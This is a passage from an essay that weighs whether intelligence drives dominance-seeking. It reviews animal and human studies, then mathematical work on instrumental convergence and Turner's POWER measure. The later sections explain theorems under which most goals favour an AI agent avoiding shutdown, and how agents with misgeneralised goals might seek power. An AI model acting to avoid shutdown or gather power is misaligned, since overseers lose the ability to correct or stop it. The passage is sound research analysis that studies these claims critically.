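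Outside the primates, strict hierarchies are common in animals with small brains. Biologists first described dominance in farmyard hens. When several female paper wasps found a nest together, the dominant one lays most of the eggs. Hobson, Mønster and DeDeo (2018), in *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies*, compared patterns of aggression in 172 groups from 85 species, including wasps, fish and primates. In 77% of the groups, the attacks fitted a simple rule of attacking any animal of lower rank. In another 13%, animals concentrated on those just below them, and in 9% on those far below. Both habits seem to need more detailed information about rank. These more complex patterns were scattered across the animal family tree, with no special prominence among primates, and groups of the same species sometimes differed.

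Hobson and colleagues also simulated groups of ten animals that could not tell opponents apart and reacted only to their own record of wins and losses. Hierarchies still formed, most of them with the simple pattern. The mechanism is the winner-loser effect, in which winning a fight makes an animal more likely to win the next one, and losing makes it more likely to lose again. Dehnen, Arbon and colleagues report in *How feedback and feed-forward mechanisms link determinants of social dominance* that researchers have observed this effect in invertebrates, fish, reptiles, birds and mammals. The effect can last for months. Amazon mollies (small fish) that lost repeatedly early in life ranked at the bottom of groups of three about 20 weeks later.

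The same review has good evidence for the incentive explanation. Fruit flies fight harder over food when they have gone without it, and male house crickets fight harder over a female when they have had no access to females. These conditions change how much the food or female is worth to the insects, not how intelligent the insects are.

### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Comparing close relatives is a better way to study the role of intelligence than comparing wasps with apes, which differ in too many other ways. Chimpanzees and bonobos have similar brains, but for decades researchers described chimpanzees as violent and bonobos as peaceful. According to the self-domestication hypothesis, this difference arose because natural selection acted against aggressive male bonobos, much as breeders selected tamer dogs.

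*Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) compares 12 male bonobos in the Democratic Republic of Congo with 14 male chimpanzees in Tanzania, observed for more than 9,000 hours in total. The bonobos were involved in aggression 2.8 times as often as the chimpanzees, and in physical aggression 3.0 times as often. Attacks on females made up 32% of the chimpanzee incidents but only 3% of the bonobo incidents. In both species, males that made more physical attacks mated more often with females who appeared fertile.

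Coalitions may explain why male chimpanzees fight less often than male bonobos. Chimpanzees attacked with male allies in 13.2% of cases, compared with 1.0% for bonobos. A male chimpanzee who starts a fight may also face his opponent's allies, and he can be killed. He also needs the other males in his community to defend its territory. A male bonobo usually faces one opponent, so aggression is less risky. Brian Hare, who helped develop the self-domestication hypothesis, told The New York Times (2024) that parts of it needed refinement, but added that chimpanzees, unlike bonobos, commit murder.

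The threefold gap may not hold for the two species in general. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026) watched 22 zoo groups and found no overall difference between the species in the rate of aggression (*Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*). Groups of the same species varied a great deal. Two of the three most aggressive groups were bonobos, and so were two of the three least aggressive. The species did differ in who attacked whom, with female bonobos attacking males more than female chimpanzees did.

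Female bonobos often outrank males, even though males are larger. Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of female power in bonobos*, examined 1,786 conflicts between the sexes in six wild communities. On average, males gave way in 61% of conflicts, but the figure ranged from 18% in one community in 2016 to 100% in another in 1998. Such a wide range within one species is hard to attribute to differences in intelligence.

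Surbeck and colleagues tested three explanations for female power, and only coalitions among females predicted it. Females directed 85% of their coalitions at males, and they won more conflicts in communities and years with more coalitions. The second explanation was that when males are numerous, they fight each other more and some lose so often that females overtake them. The third was that when several females are fertile at once, no male can monopolise them, so males gain less from coercion. Neither the proportion of males nor the overlap in fertility predicted female power. The evidence for coalitions is fairly weak, since it comes from 15 yearly records of five communities, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis allowed its strength to vary between communities. Female power may also lead to coalitions, by making it safer for females to gang up on males.

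Female bonobos usually leave the community they were born in, so most of these allies are probably not close kin. Ecology may let them cooperate. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* describes the usual argument that fruit is more plentiful and reliable in bonobo forests, so females can stay together all year, whereas female chimpanzees often have to search for food alone. Kinship matters more for males. A male bonobo's strongest bond is often with his mother, and *Sex-specific association patterns in bonobos and chimpanzees reflect species differences in cooperation* notes that sons whose mothers support them mate more.

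### Tolerant and despotic macaques

Macaques offer a similar comparison with more species. All macaques live in groups with several males and females, and the females stay in the group where they were born. But the species differ in social tolerance, which primatologists divide into four grades. Rhesus macaques, in the least tolerant grade, bite hard, seldom make up after fights and have formal signals of submission. Tonkean macaques are in the most tolerant grade, and their subordinates often fight back.

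Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025), in *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, gave the same tests to 60 rhesus macaques and 40 Barbary macaques, a more tolerant species. One test checked whether a monkey looked up when a person did. The others measured how long it stared when a person acted oddly, for example by seeing a fruit go into one box and then reaching into another, empty one. A monkey that expects people to act on what they know should stare longer at the odd reach. The two species did about equally well on each test. When the tests were combined, Barbary macaques were more likely to do well across all of them, the opposite of what one would expect if more despotic species were cleverer.

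Tolerant macaques seem to have better self-control. Silvere, Lamy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward neuroanatomical and cognitive foundations of macaque social tolerance grades*, attribute such differences to the demands of each species' social life and describe general cognitive ability as broadly similar across macaques. They also found that the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion and social behaviour, was larger in tolerant species. The scans can't show whether a larger amygdala makes a monkey tolerant or living in a tolerant society requires a larger amygdala.

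The grades themselves are only a rough guide. In *Dominance style only partially predicts differences in neophobia and social tolerance*, steepness ranged from 0.16 to 0.29 across four species and matched their grades only in part. The species with steeper hierarchies also had more individuals getting food in a feeding test, not fewer. (These values are far below the 0.84 average that Spicher and colleagues give for African and Asian monkeys, presumably because the two studies estimated steepness differently.)

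Both pairs of relatives count against a strong form of the motive explanation, in which a species' intelligence determines its appetite for rank. Intelligence could still have a weak effect that ecology and social life outweigh. Like other comparisons between species, these two can't distinguish the incentive explanation from the competition explanation.

### Inherited rank in spotted hyenas

A female macaque usually takes a rank close to her mother's. The same is largely true of spotted hyenas, which are only distantly related to primates. A hyena mother supports her cub in disputes with the young of lower-ranking females, and the cub comes to rank just below her. Marion East and colleagues reported in 2009 that adopted cubs took a rank below their adoptive mother, so cubs do not inherit rank through genes for strength or cleverness.

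Female hyenas also outrank most of the males that join their clan from elsewhere, mostly because those males have left behind the relatives who would support them. Colin Vullioud and colleagues found evidence for this in 2019 when they tested the older idea that females' slightly larger size or unusual aggressiveness gave them the advantage. In eight clans in Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater, when two hyenas met alone, the one with more clan members likely to take its side tended to win, whatever the sex and body mass of the two.

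Hyenas do not always keep the rank they inherit. Also in 2019, Eli Strauss and Kay Holekamp analysed 27 years of records covering five generations of wild hyenas in Kenya. Hyenas that repeatedly formed coalitions with their main allies were likely to rise above their inherited rank. Changes in rank affected how many offspring an animal left over its lifetime, and because the offspring inherited the new rank, a small rise could grow into a large advantage for later generations. Keeping good allies may take intelligence, but neither study measured intelligence, and a hyena with a high-ranking mother starts with a large advantage however intelligent it is.

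### Which sex dominates

Males and females of the same species have similar intelligence, so contests between them offer another comparison. In *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies*, Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues (2025) compared 121 primate species, with counts of wins for 151 populations. Females won more than 90% of contests with males in 20 populations, and males won more than 90% in 25. In the other 106, neither sex won more than 90%.

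Size and mating system predicted much of the variation. Females won a median of 84% of contests where the sexes were equally large, while males tended to win where they were more than 50% heavier. Females also did better in trees, where they can escape more easily. They won 92% of contests on average in species that live in pairs, 82% in solitary species and only 18% in species that live in groups. Huchard and colleagues attribute this partly to females' control over mating and partly to competition among females, which favours females that can fight. Lewis, Kirk and Gosselin-Ildari (2023), in *Evolutionary Patterns of Intersexual Power*, emphasised male power more and found it to be the most common arrangement, but they too linked it to larger males and to groups with many females.

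Huchard and colleagues found that species in which females form coalitions were no more likely than other species to have dominant females, which seems to contradict the bonobo and hyena results. But they recorded only whether females formed coalitions, whereas Surbeck and colleagues measured how often. Coalitions may also be only one of several ways females gain power, and a female lemur as large as any male may not need them. Huchard and colleagues tested most of the factors one at a time, although many are correlated, so their results do not show which ones matter most.

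### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

The evidence so far supports Zador and LeCun's general claim that intelligence does not by itself make a species domineering, but the examples in their Scientific American article are weaker. They chose Asian elephants, whose females have no clear hierarchy. In 2017 Shermin de Silva and colleagues compared Asian elephants in Sri Lanka with African savannah elephants in Kenya and found that the African females do have a clear hierarchy, with older animals outranking younger ones. The team had expected this difference because the Sri Lankan habitat is more productive and its climate more stable, which leaves less to fight over. If Zador and LeCun had chosen the African species, their example would have been of intelligent females with a hierarchy. The contrast between the two species supports their conclusion better than the Asian elephants alone,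 since there is no reason to think that African elephants are more intelligent.

Female orangutans live mostly apart, but they can attack each other. Anna Marzec and colleagues described a single case in 2016, in which a young Bornean female and a male attacked an older female, who died of her injuries. Dominance also persists in solitary primates more generally, as the 82% figure for solitary species shows.

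The testosterone claim is harder to judge, because the hormone responds to contests as well as influencing them. In 1990, John Wingfield and colleagues proposed the challenge hypothesis, based largely on birds, that a male's testosterone rises above its normal breeding level when rivals challenge him and stays lower when he has young to care for. Martin Muller and Richard Wrangham tested the idea on wild chimpanzees in Uganda and reported in 2004 that males became more aggressive, and their testosterone rose, when females who had already given birth were sexually receptive. High-ranking males also had more testosterone, which may be because it helped them to rise or because holding a high rank involves more fights.

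Dominant females count against the claim. Female bonobos have far more power than female chimpanzees, but *Plasma Testosterone and Androstenedione Levels Follow the Same Sex-Specific Patterns* reports that testosterone differs between the sexes in the same way in both species. Female spotted hyenas outrank most males, but Wolfgang Goymann and colleagues reported in 2001 that the females have less testosterone than adult males. Spicher and colleagues found that female hierarchies in primates are as steep as male ones. Their comparison may understate how hard males compete, since it leaves out species in which one male drives all his rivals from the group.

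Zador and LeCun claim that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. The best evidence for this also comes from females. In a study of wild meerkats published in 2021, Christine Drea and colleagues gave pregnant dominant females a drug that blocks testosterone and related hormones. The females showed less dominance behaviour, and their pups were less aggressive. Because this was an experiment, it shows that such hormones can affect how strongly an animal asserts its rank, not just that the two are correlated. It does little to explain why some species have strict hierarchies and others do not. Testing Zador and LeCun's comparison would require measuring dominance-seeking, testosterone and intelligence in the same animals.

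### Foragers who resist domination

Humans are by far the most intelligent primates, yet many small foraging societies have no chiefs. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed descriptions of these and small tribal societies, and argued that they are equal because their members work to keep them that way. When a man gives orders or boasts, the others criticise and mock him, ignore him, move away or, in extreme cases, kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the followers together dominate anyone who tries to lead by force. Richard Lee described a mild example among the !Kung of the Kalahari. When a hunter brings in a large animal, the others complain about how thin it is so that he does not think of himself as a chief.

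Boehm thought that some people in these societies still wanted to dominate others and that the rest had to stay watchful. If he is right, intelligence and language make it easier for weaker people to combine against a strong one, as female bonobos do without language. Trying to dominate then brings less benefit, and open attempts become rare even though the motive survives. That fits the incentive explanation better than the idea that intelligence either creates or removes a desire for power.

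Other anthropologists give more weight to how foragers live. James Woodburn argued in 1982 that where people eat food soon after they get it, everyone has direct access to food and weapons and can leave a bully behind. Boehm replied that egalitarian behaviour appears in too many different settings for ecology to fully explain it. Boehm's evidence also has limits. Equality among men often coexisted with inequality between men and women, and Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that recent mobile foragers are a poor guide to the human past, because many earlier foragers probably lived in larger, more settled and less equal societies.

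The peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast of North America show how much the food supply can affect rank. They were also foragers, but they caught salmon in huge seasonal runs, stored the fish and controlled the best fishing places. They had hereditary nobles and kept slaves. Unlike the !Kung, who moved often and stored little, they had a resource that a few families could own and defend. Nobody supposes that they were more intelligent than the !Kung.

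## Whether cleverer individuals rank higher or want power more

Comparing individuals within one group avoids many of the problems of comparing species. Members of a group share a diet, a mating system and an evolutionary history, so none of these can explain why one outranks another. But rank can affect how well an animal does on a test, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Most animal studies also record only rank, so they provide little evidence about whether cleverer animals want power more.

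### Starlings and pheasants

One of the strongest correlations between learning speed and rank comes from a small study, *The relation between social rank, neophobia and individual learning in starlings* (2006). Boogert, Reader and Laland kept 15 wild-caught males in three groups of five. They tested each bird alone with a mealworm in a dish, covering more and more of the dish with a lid that the bird had to peck aside. In all three groups, the birds that learned fastest also tended to get to food and water first. The correlation was 0.9 in each group, the value for two rankings of five birds that match except that two neighbours are swapped.

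Boogert and colleagues also ranked the birds by who drove whom away. This ranking was strongly related to learning in one group and hardly at all in the other two, and it did not match the order at food and water. So the fast learners got more food and water without clearly dominating the others. They may simply have been keener to eat, since the birds that fed soonest in an unfamiliar cage also learned fastest.

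Higher-ranking male pheasants did better on a spatial task, even when rank was measured by aggression. In *Group social rank is associated with performance on a spatial learning task*, Langley, van Horik and colleagues (2018) penned 18 males with 16 females and recorded 367 aggressive encounters between the males. They tested 15 of the males, one at a time, on a choice between two tunnels, only one of which led out of the test area. Males one standard deviation higher in rank had 2.8 times the odds of choosing correctly, equivalent to the difference between 50% correct and about 74%. High-ranking males were no quicker to start, so they were probably not more motivated. However, they didn't improve faster over the trials.

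This result could mean that good learners rise in rank or that high rank improves performance. In *The relationship between social rank and spatial learning in pheasants, Phasianus colchicus* (Langley, van Horik and colleagues, 2018), the same team tried to separate these explanations by testing birds before they had an adult rank. They tested how well 149 eight-week-old chicks learned which of two covered wells held a mealworm, and released them two weeks later. The following spring they caught adult males at the same site and recorded which birds dominated which in a large aviary.

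Only eight males had both a chick score and an adult rank. Their accuracy at the end of the chick test did not correlate with their adult rank. Chicks that needed fewer trials to learn the task tended to rank higher (correlation −0.52), but with eight birds a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in five. The study found no good evidence that clever chicks become dominant, but was too small to rule this out.

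Langley and colleagues found better evidence that a bird's surroundings affect its performance. They also housed adult males in separate pens with no rivals, and randomly assigned each male two or four females. Among the eight males that completed 100 trials of the same task, those with four females chose correctly more often than those with two. Males that ranked higher in the group aviary also learned faster, even though they had no rivals in the test pens. Langley and colleagues suggest that the effects of winning and losing fights carry over into later tests. However, five of the eight took the test before the researchers recorded their rank in the aviary, so the result doesn't show whether high rank or faster learning came first.

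### How rank changes test scores

Mice provide clearer evidence that rank can change performance. Barnard and Luo tested laboratory mice in a maze before and after housing them in pairs. According to Boogert and colleagues, the two mice in a pair did equally well before they met, but afterwards the dominant one did better in the early trials. Subordinates that had been attacked more often did worse.

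In crab-eating macaques, high rank seems to have made performance worse. Bunnell and Perkins reported in 1980 that low-ranking monkeys learned best when tested alone. Monkeys tended to do better when they fell in rank and worse when they rose. The researchers kept removing monkeys from the group for testing and putting them back, which may have forced the dominant ones to keep defending their positions. If so, stress explains the results in both species, because it fell mainly on the subordinate mice and the dominant macaques.

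Captivity may increase this stress. In captive pairs of mountain chickadees, which have to remember where they store food, the dominant bird did better on a test of spatial memory. *Social dominance has limited effects on spatial cognition*, a study of wild chickadees, argues that captive birds may clash unnaturally often, which would exaggerate the harm of being subordinate. The summary published with its data, *Social dominance status is associated with differences in spatial cognitive flexibility*, reports that in the harsh conditions high in the mountains, higher-ranking birds were better at learning where to find food when the old location no longer had any.

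Low-ranking animals may also hide what they know. For *Low-status monkeys "play dumb" when learning in mixed social groups*, Christine Drea and Kim Wallen trained a colony of 55 rhesus macaques to split on command into high-status and low-status families, then taught them which colours went with food. Monkeys from dominant families did well in every condition, but subordinates did well only when the dominant families were absent. The subordinates had learned the colours but did not use this knowledge in front of higher-ranking monkeys. Aggression was rare during the tests, so they were probably holding back by choice. If the colony had been tested only as a whole, the low-ranking monkeys would have looked like slow learners.

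### Baboons and rats

To prevent such interference, Martina, Cowlishaw and Carter (2020), in *Exploring individual variation in associative learning abilities through an operant conditioning task*, waited until each baboon was out of sight of the others. They offered 38 wild chacma baboons in Namibia two piles of maize, one red and one green, and made one colour taste bitter. There was a drought, and the baboons ate the bitter maize too. None showed any sign of learning, so although rank had no effect, the experiment can't show whether rank and learning ability are related.

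*Cognitive flexibility and sociality in Guinea baboons (Papio papio)* (Gullstrand, Claidière and Fagot, 2024) had far more data on each animal. Its 18 captive baboons could enter touch-screen booths whenever they liked. They had to pick the shape or colour that earned food, and the rule changed once a baboon had mastered it. The researchers counted how often each baboon kept following the old rule, and inferred rank from which baboons displaced others at the booths. The correlation between rank and these errors was −0.03, but with only 18 animals the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.47 to 0.46.

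Baboons with more social connections made fewer errors (a correlation of −0.73). This would fit the idea that ability helps an animal gain allies more than rank, but practice could account for much of the result. Gullstrand and colleagues measured connections by which baboons used neighbouring booths at the same time, so a baboon that spent more time in the booths would meet more companions and also get more practice. In their data, the number of test sessions each baboon contributed has a correlation of about 0.89 with its connectedness.

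Subordinate animals sometimes appear cleverer than dominant ones. Zarfsaz, Heysieattalab and colleagues (2025), in *Social subordination is associated with better cognitive performance and higher theta coherence*, tested 21 male rats, housed in threes, in a T-shaped maze. Subordinates were faster than dominants on the easier version of the task, averaging 49 seconds compared with 69, but not on the harder one. Despite the paper's title, they were not significantly more accurate. There is also some evidence from spotted hyenas. According to Gullstrand and colleagues, a 2020 study found that low-ranking hyenas had better self-control than high-ranking ones when they lived in large groups. Low-ranking animals may get more practice at restraint because they often have to wait their turn.

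### Improving memory with drugs

A more direct test is to change an animal's ability and see whether its rank changes too. Chou, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Potential cross-species correlations in social hierarchy and memory*, came close to this in mice. They ranked mice with the tube test, in which two mice enter a narrow tube from opposite ends and one forces the other to back out. Higher-ranking mice were better at recognising objects they had seen before. The researchers then injected young mice daily for two weeks with one of two drugs, sodium butyrate or rolipram. Treated mice remembered objects better than untreated ones and won more tube contests.

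This is the best animal evidence that greater ability can raise rank. But both drugs affect the brain in many ways, and they may have made the mice bolder or more energetic as well as improving their memory. Even if the extra wins came from better memory, we would not know whether the treated mice wanted to win more or were just better at it.

### Intelligence and leadership in humans

Researchers have studied separately whether intelligent people gain power, whether they want it more and whether they are more manipulative, and there is most data on the first question. In 2004, Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, which included both becoming a leader and leading well. The correlation was 0.21 before correcting for the narrow range of ability in many of the samples.

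These correlations are modest. If intelligence and leadership both follow a normal distribution and their correlation is 0.27, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people will also score higher on leadership about 59% of the time. Judge and colleagues found a stronger relationship when they measured intelligence by other people's impressions instead of test scores. Seeming clever may help people become leaders, or people may assume that their leaders are clever.

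Swedish military records help separate cause from effect. For decades nearly all Swedish men took an intelligence test at about 18, before they had careers, so holding power can't have raised their scores. In a 2018 study of more than a million of these men, Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer found that the median chief executive of a large company had scored higher than about 83% of men. Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues reported in 2017 that Swedish politicians also scored higher, on average, than other men, including their own brothers, so differences in family background can't fully explain their success.

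More intelligence may not always help. In a 2017 study of 379 managers by John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton, colleagues rated more intelligent managers as better leaders up to an IQ of about 120, but ratings fell above that. One possible reason is that very intelligent managers are harder for their colleagues to understand.

### Do intelligent people want power more?

There is less evidence on whether cleverer people want power more. Kim-Yin Chan and Fritz Drasgow developed a questionnaire on the motivation to lead, which asks whether people enjoy leading, feel a duty to lead and would lead without expecting anything in return. They gave it to military recruits and students in Singapore and to students in the United States. In their 2001 study, general cognitive ability had little or no relationship with the motivation to lead.

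Someone may accept a leading role out of duty rather than a desire for power. Psychologists measure the desire for power separately, as the power motive, by scoring how often people mention influencing others when they make up stories about pictures. In a 1982 study of managers at the American telephone company AT&T, David McClelland and Richard Boyatzis found that those who combined a fairly strong power motive with self-control and little need to be liked had risen further after 8 and 16 years, but only in non-technical jobs. In engineering jobs, promotion probably depended more on technical skill. Ambition and ability can therefore both help people rise, even if abler people are no more ambitious.

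Standing for election is a sign of ambition that doesn't depend on a questionnaire. In the Swedish data, even losing candidates had above-average scores. But parties choose whom to nominate, so this may reflect what parties look for more than who wants to stand. Intelligent people may also be more willing to stand because they are more likely to win. Under this incentive explanation, they need not value power more than others do.

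### Intelligence and manipulation

Psychologists group Machiavellianism with narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance) and psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsiveness) as the "dark triad". In 2013, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues proposed that intelligent people might be more manipulative because they are better at it (the "evil genius" idea), or that less intelligent people might manipulate others to make up for what they lack. The researchers combined 48 samples and found no consistent relationship between general mental ability and any of the three traits, with average correlations close to zero.

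A larger 2022 review of 143 studies by Moritz Michels also found no meaningful relationship between intelligence and Machiavellianism or narcissism, and a small negative one with psychopathy. Most of these studies measure these traits by asking people about themselves, and a clever manipulator might not answer honestly. The results also concern people's willingness to manipulate others, so intelligent people could still be better at it when they try.

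Manipulativeness also doesn't seem to be a reliable way to gain power. Cameron Anderson and colleagues measured the personalities of students and then, about 14 years later, how much power they had at work. Selfish, combative and manipulative people had gained no more power than others. They behaved more aggressively, which helped them, but they were also less generous, which hurt them about as much.

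### Which route to status does ability serve?

Anderson's result makes sense if people can rise through prestige as well as dominance, as Henrich and Gil-White proposed. Joey Cheng and colleagues compared the two routes in a 2013 experiment. Groups of students who did not know each other had to agree on which supplies would matter most after a crash landing on the moon. Students whom the others rated as dominant had more influence over the group's decision, and so did those rated as prestigious. The two ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

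Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022) argue in *Dominance in Humans* that coercion matters for human status, contrary to researchers who think it hardly does. They cite a survey in which coercive authority contributed to leadership in 59% of traditional societies. They also reanalysed 46 studies from 33 non-industrial societies, using men's physical strength and size as a sign of dominance and hunting success as a sign of prestige. Both predicted how many surviving children a man had, with effects of 0.18 for strength and size and 0.30 for hunting success, on a scale close to that of a correlation. These measures are crude, since a strong man may never threaten anyone and strength also helps with hunting.

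Intelligence should help people gain prestige more than dominance, because prestige depends on having skills or knowledge that others value. The most direct evidence comes from young children. Chou and colleagues had preschool children play a competitive game in groups of four, and found that those who came first had better memories than those who came last. They then used questionnaires to learn how another 175 children got toys and other things they wanted. Children with better memories more often used friendly methods, such as cooperating or offering something in return. Memory was unrelated to the use of force or threats, although children who used them more were also more dominant.

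The questionnaires may exaggerate the link between better memory and friendly methods. Teachers judged the children's memory from classroom behaviour, and a teacher who likes a child may rate that child as both cleverer and kinder. If the finding is right, it fits the incentive explanation well. Preschool teachers forbid hitting and grabbing, and other children avoid those who do it, so a child who remembers what happened last time has good reason to try something else. That child may still want the toy just as much as one who grabs it.

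Children use less physical force as they grow up. Zeng and colleagues report that dominance hierarchies appear in groups of children as young as two, but matter less from middle childhood onwards as prestige becomes more important. Better impulse control and the rules that children learn both contribute to this change. Older children still use coercion, but they rely more on ridicule, gossip and exclusion, which adults are less likely to punish. According to the psychologist Patricia Hawley, the children who are most successful at getting what they want combine aggression with helpfulness.

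Prestige can also give someone the power to coerce. Zeng and colleagues point out that a respected person attracts followers, who can then help punish rivals or disloyal group members. In modern societies, prestige can bring wealth or official authority over others. An engineer whose skill earns her respect and then the job of chief executive can fire people, whether or not she wanted that power.

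### Are the people who seek power rarely the smartest?

Zador and LeCun's claim is true of most people who seek power, but mainly because the most intelligent people are so few. Suppose that intelligence and ambition were both normally distributed and had a correlation of 0.27, which is what Judge and colleagues found for intelligence and leadership. About 28% of the most intelligent 1% of people would then be among the most ambitious tenth, nearly three times the share in the whole population. But the most intelligent 1% would still make up less than 3% of that ambitious tenth.

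The claim is therefore weak evidence against a link between intelligence and the desire for power. The near-zero results for the motivation to lead and for Machiavellianism are better evidence, though they measure that desire only indirectly. The claim is misleading about people who hold power, who tend to be more intelligent than average but are seldom the most intelligent people available. For each head of a large company, Adams and colleagues found more than a hundred other Swedish managers with a better combination of intelligence, personality scores and height.

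## Mathematical results on power as a means to most goals

Studies of animals and people rarely separate wanting power from being good at getting it. Researchers can separate the two in a mathematical model because they choose what the agent wants. If an agent that cares only about making paperclips still seeks power, then power must be useful for making paperclips. Several researchers have tried to prove that power is useful in this way for most goals.

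### Bostrom's thesis

*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), defends two theses. One, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a brilliant machine might want only to count grains of sand. This is close to Zador and LeCun's claim that intelligence supplies means and not goals. The thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't show that the intelligent machines people actually build won't want power.

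The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's list includes staying alive, keeping one's final goals, reasoning better and acquiring resources. Later writers treat most of these as forms of power. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because nobody would say that people have a drive to file a tax return, even though filing one keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with many of their other aims.

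Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, like Thorstad, distinguishes the claim that power would help most agents from the claim that most agents will pursue it. Gallow writes that being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. To predict whether an agent will pursue power, we need to know what the agent would have to give up to try, how likely it is to succeed and what else it could do instead. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that arguments for instrumental convergence need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

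### POWER, and a fork with four end states

Turner and colleagues gave the first claim a precise form. They model the world as a finite set of states, such as positions in a maze. The agent always knows which state it is in, and each action takes it to another state. A reward function *R* gives every state a number and represents the agent's goal. The optimal value *V*\*(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent with this goal can expect from state *s* onwards. POWER averages this value over many reward functions, with two adjustments:

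POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over *R* of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a total over many steps into a kind of average per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1. With both adjustments, a dead end that gives a reward of *r* at every step forever has a value of exactly *r*.

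Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to one end state, and the right corridor leads to a choice of three. The agent can't leave an end state once it enters. The corridors give no reward, and each end state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The highest of the four rewards is equally likely to be in any end state, so turning right is better three times in four. The best of *n* such rewards averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so the right corridor has a POWER of 3/4 and the left corridor 1/2.

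Turning right is power-seeking by this measure, but the agent turns right only when the end state with the highest reward is on that side, however many end states are there. Its rewards determine which way it goes, so the figure of three in four describes the uncertainty of an observer who doesn't know those rewards.

### Why most goals favour the larger branch

The calculation used one particular distribution of rewards, which the proof by Turner and colleagues doesn't require. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest reward lands on the left in 6 of these and on the right in 18.

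The general argument relies on swapping rewards between end states. Whenever the left end state has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of an end state on the right makes turning right best. Different assignments that favour the left remain different after this swap, so at least as many assignments must favour the right. Here the left end state can swap rewards with any of the three on the right, so at least three times as many assignments favour the right as the left. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean most of the rearrangements of any given reward function.

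The argument extends to larger worlds whenever the options that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another. It is mainly applied to shutdown, which models usually represent as a state the agent cannot leave. If there are at least two other states where the agent could remain instead, and it maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, then avoiding shutdown is best under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible futures. Survival is therefore best under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

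The mathematics is not in dispute, but it rests on strong assumptions: the world is finite and fully visible, and the agent plays perfectly. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent doesn't discount the future. Turner and colleagues point out that in some environments, most goals are better achieved without seeking POWER. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a few goals that gain a great deal from a position can raise its POWER even if most goals do slightly better elsewhere. They also conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorems don't prove this because they cover only one agent, though later researchers have calculated POWER for two.

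### Agents that plan badly or learn the wrong goal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the assumption of perfect play, which no real system meets, with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that Pac-Man can either run into the ghost and die, or survive and get an apple or a cherry, and that these three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Survival is best in four of the six possible orders. A procedure that ignores its goal and picks an outcome at random also survives two times in three. The result doesn't cover a procedure that heads for the ghost whatever its settings.

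The tendency to seek power at the fork comes from the number of options on each side, not from the agent's intelligence. A program that picked one of the four end states at random would turn right three times in four, as often as a perfect planner. Unlike the random program, the planner turns right only when doing so serves its goal.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, because people want systems that can do many different tasks. That seems plausible, but developers who can direct a system toward almost any goal can also direct it away from seeking power, and they don't choose goals at random.

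A trained system may also learn the wrong goal, as the key-collecting program did. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider all the goals that fit an agent's behaviour during training. In the video game CoinRun, developers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so its behaviour fitted both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

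Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that the agent enters an unfamiliar state where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to anything it saw in training. Training places no limits on how the agent values these new states, so the swapping argument applies to them. If the agent can keep returning to *n* of them, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit its training favour avoiding shutdown. This minimum is half for one such state and 90% for nine.

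A state counts towards *n* only if the agent's expected number of visits to it, discounted by γ, is more than one. A state where the agent can stay for good counts if the agent can reach it within 22 steps when γ is 0.9, or within 459 steps when γ is 0.99. More states therefore count for an agent that looks further ahead, and staying on is the better choice for a larger share of the possible goals.

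The result depends heavily on two of its assumptions. The first is that shutdown gives a reward only once and rewards are never negative, which favours carrying on. Designers often give an agent a small penalty for each step to make it hurry, and then stopping can be the best plan. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal at random from all those that fit. Their own example, the CoinRun agent, matches this poorly because it learned a simple goal closely connected to the intended one. If training favours simple goals, the share that leads to avoiding shutdown could be higher or lower than it is among all the goals that fit.

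### Options that power can't rank

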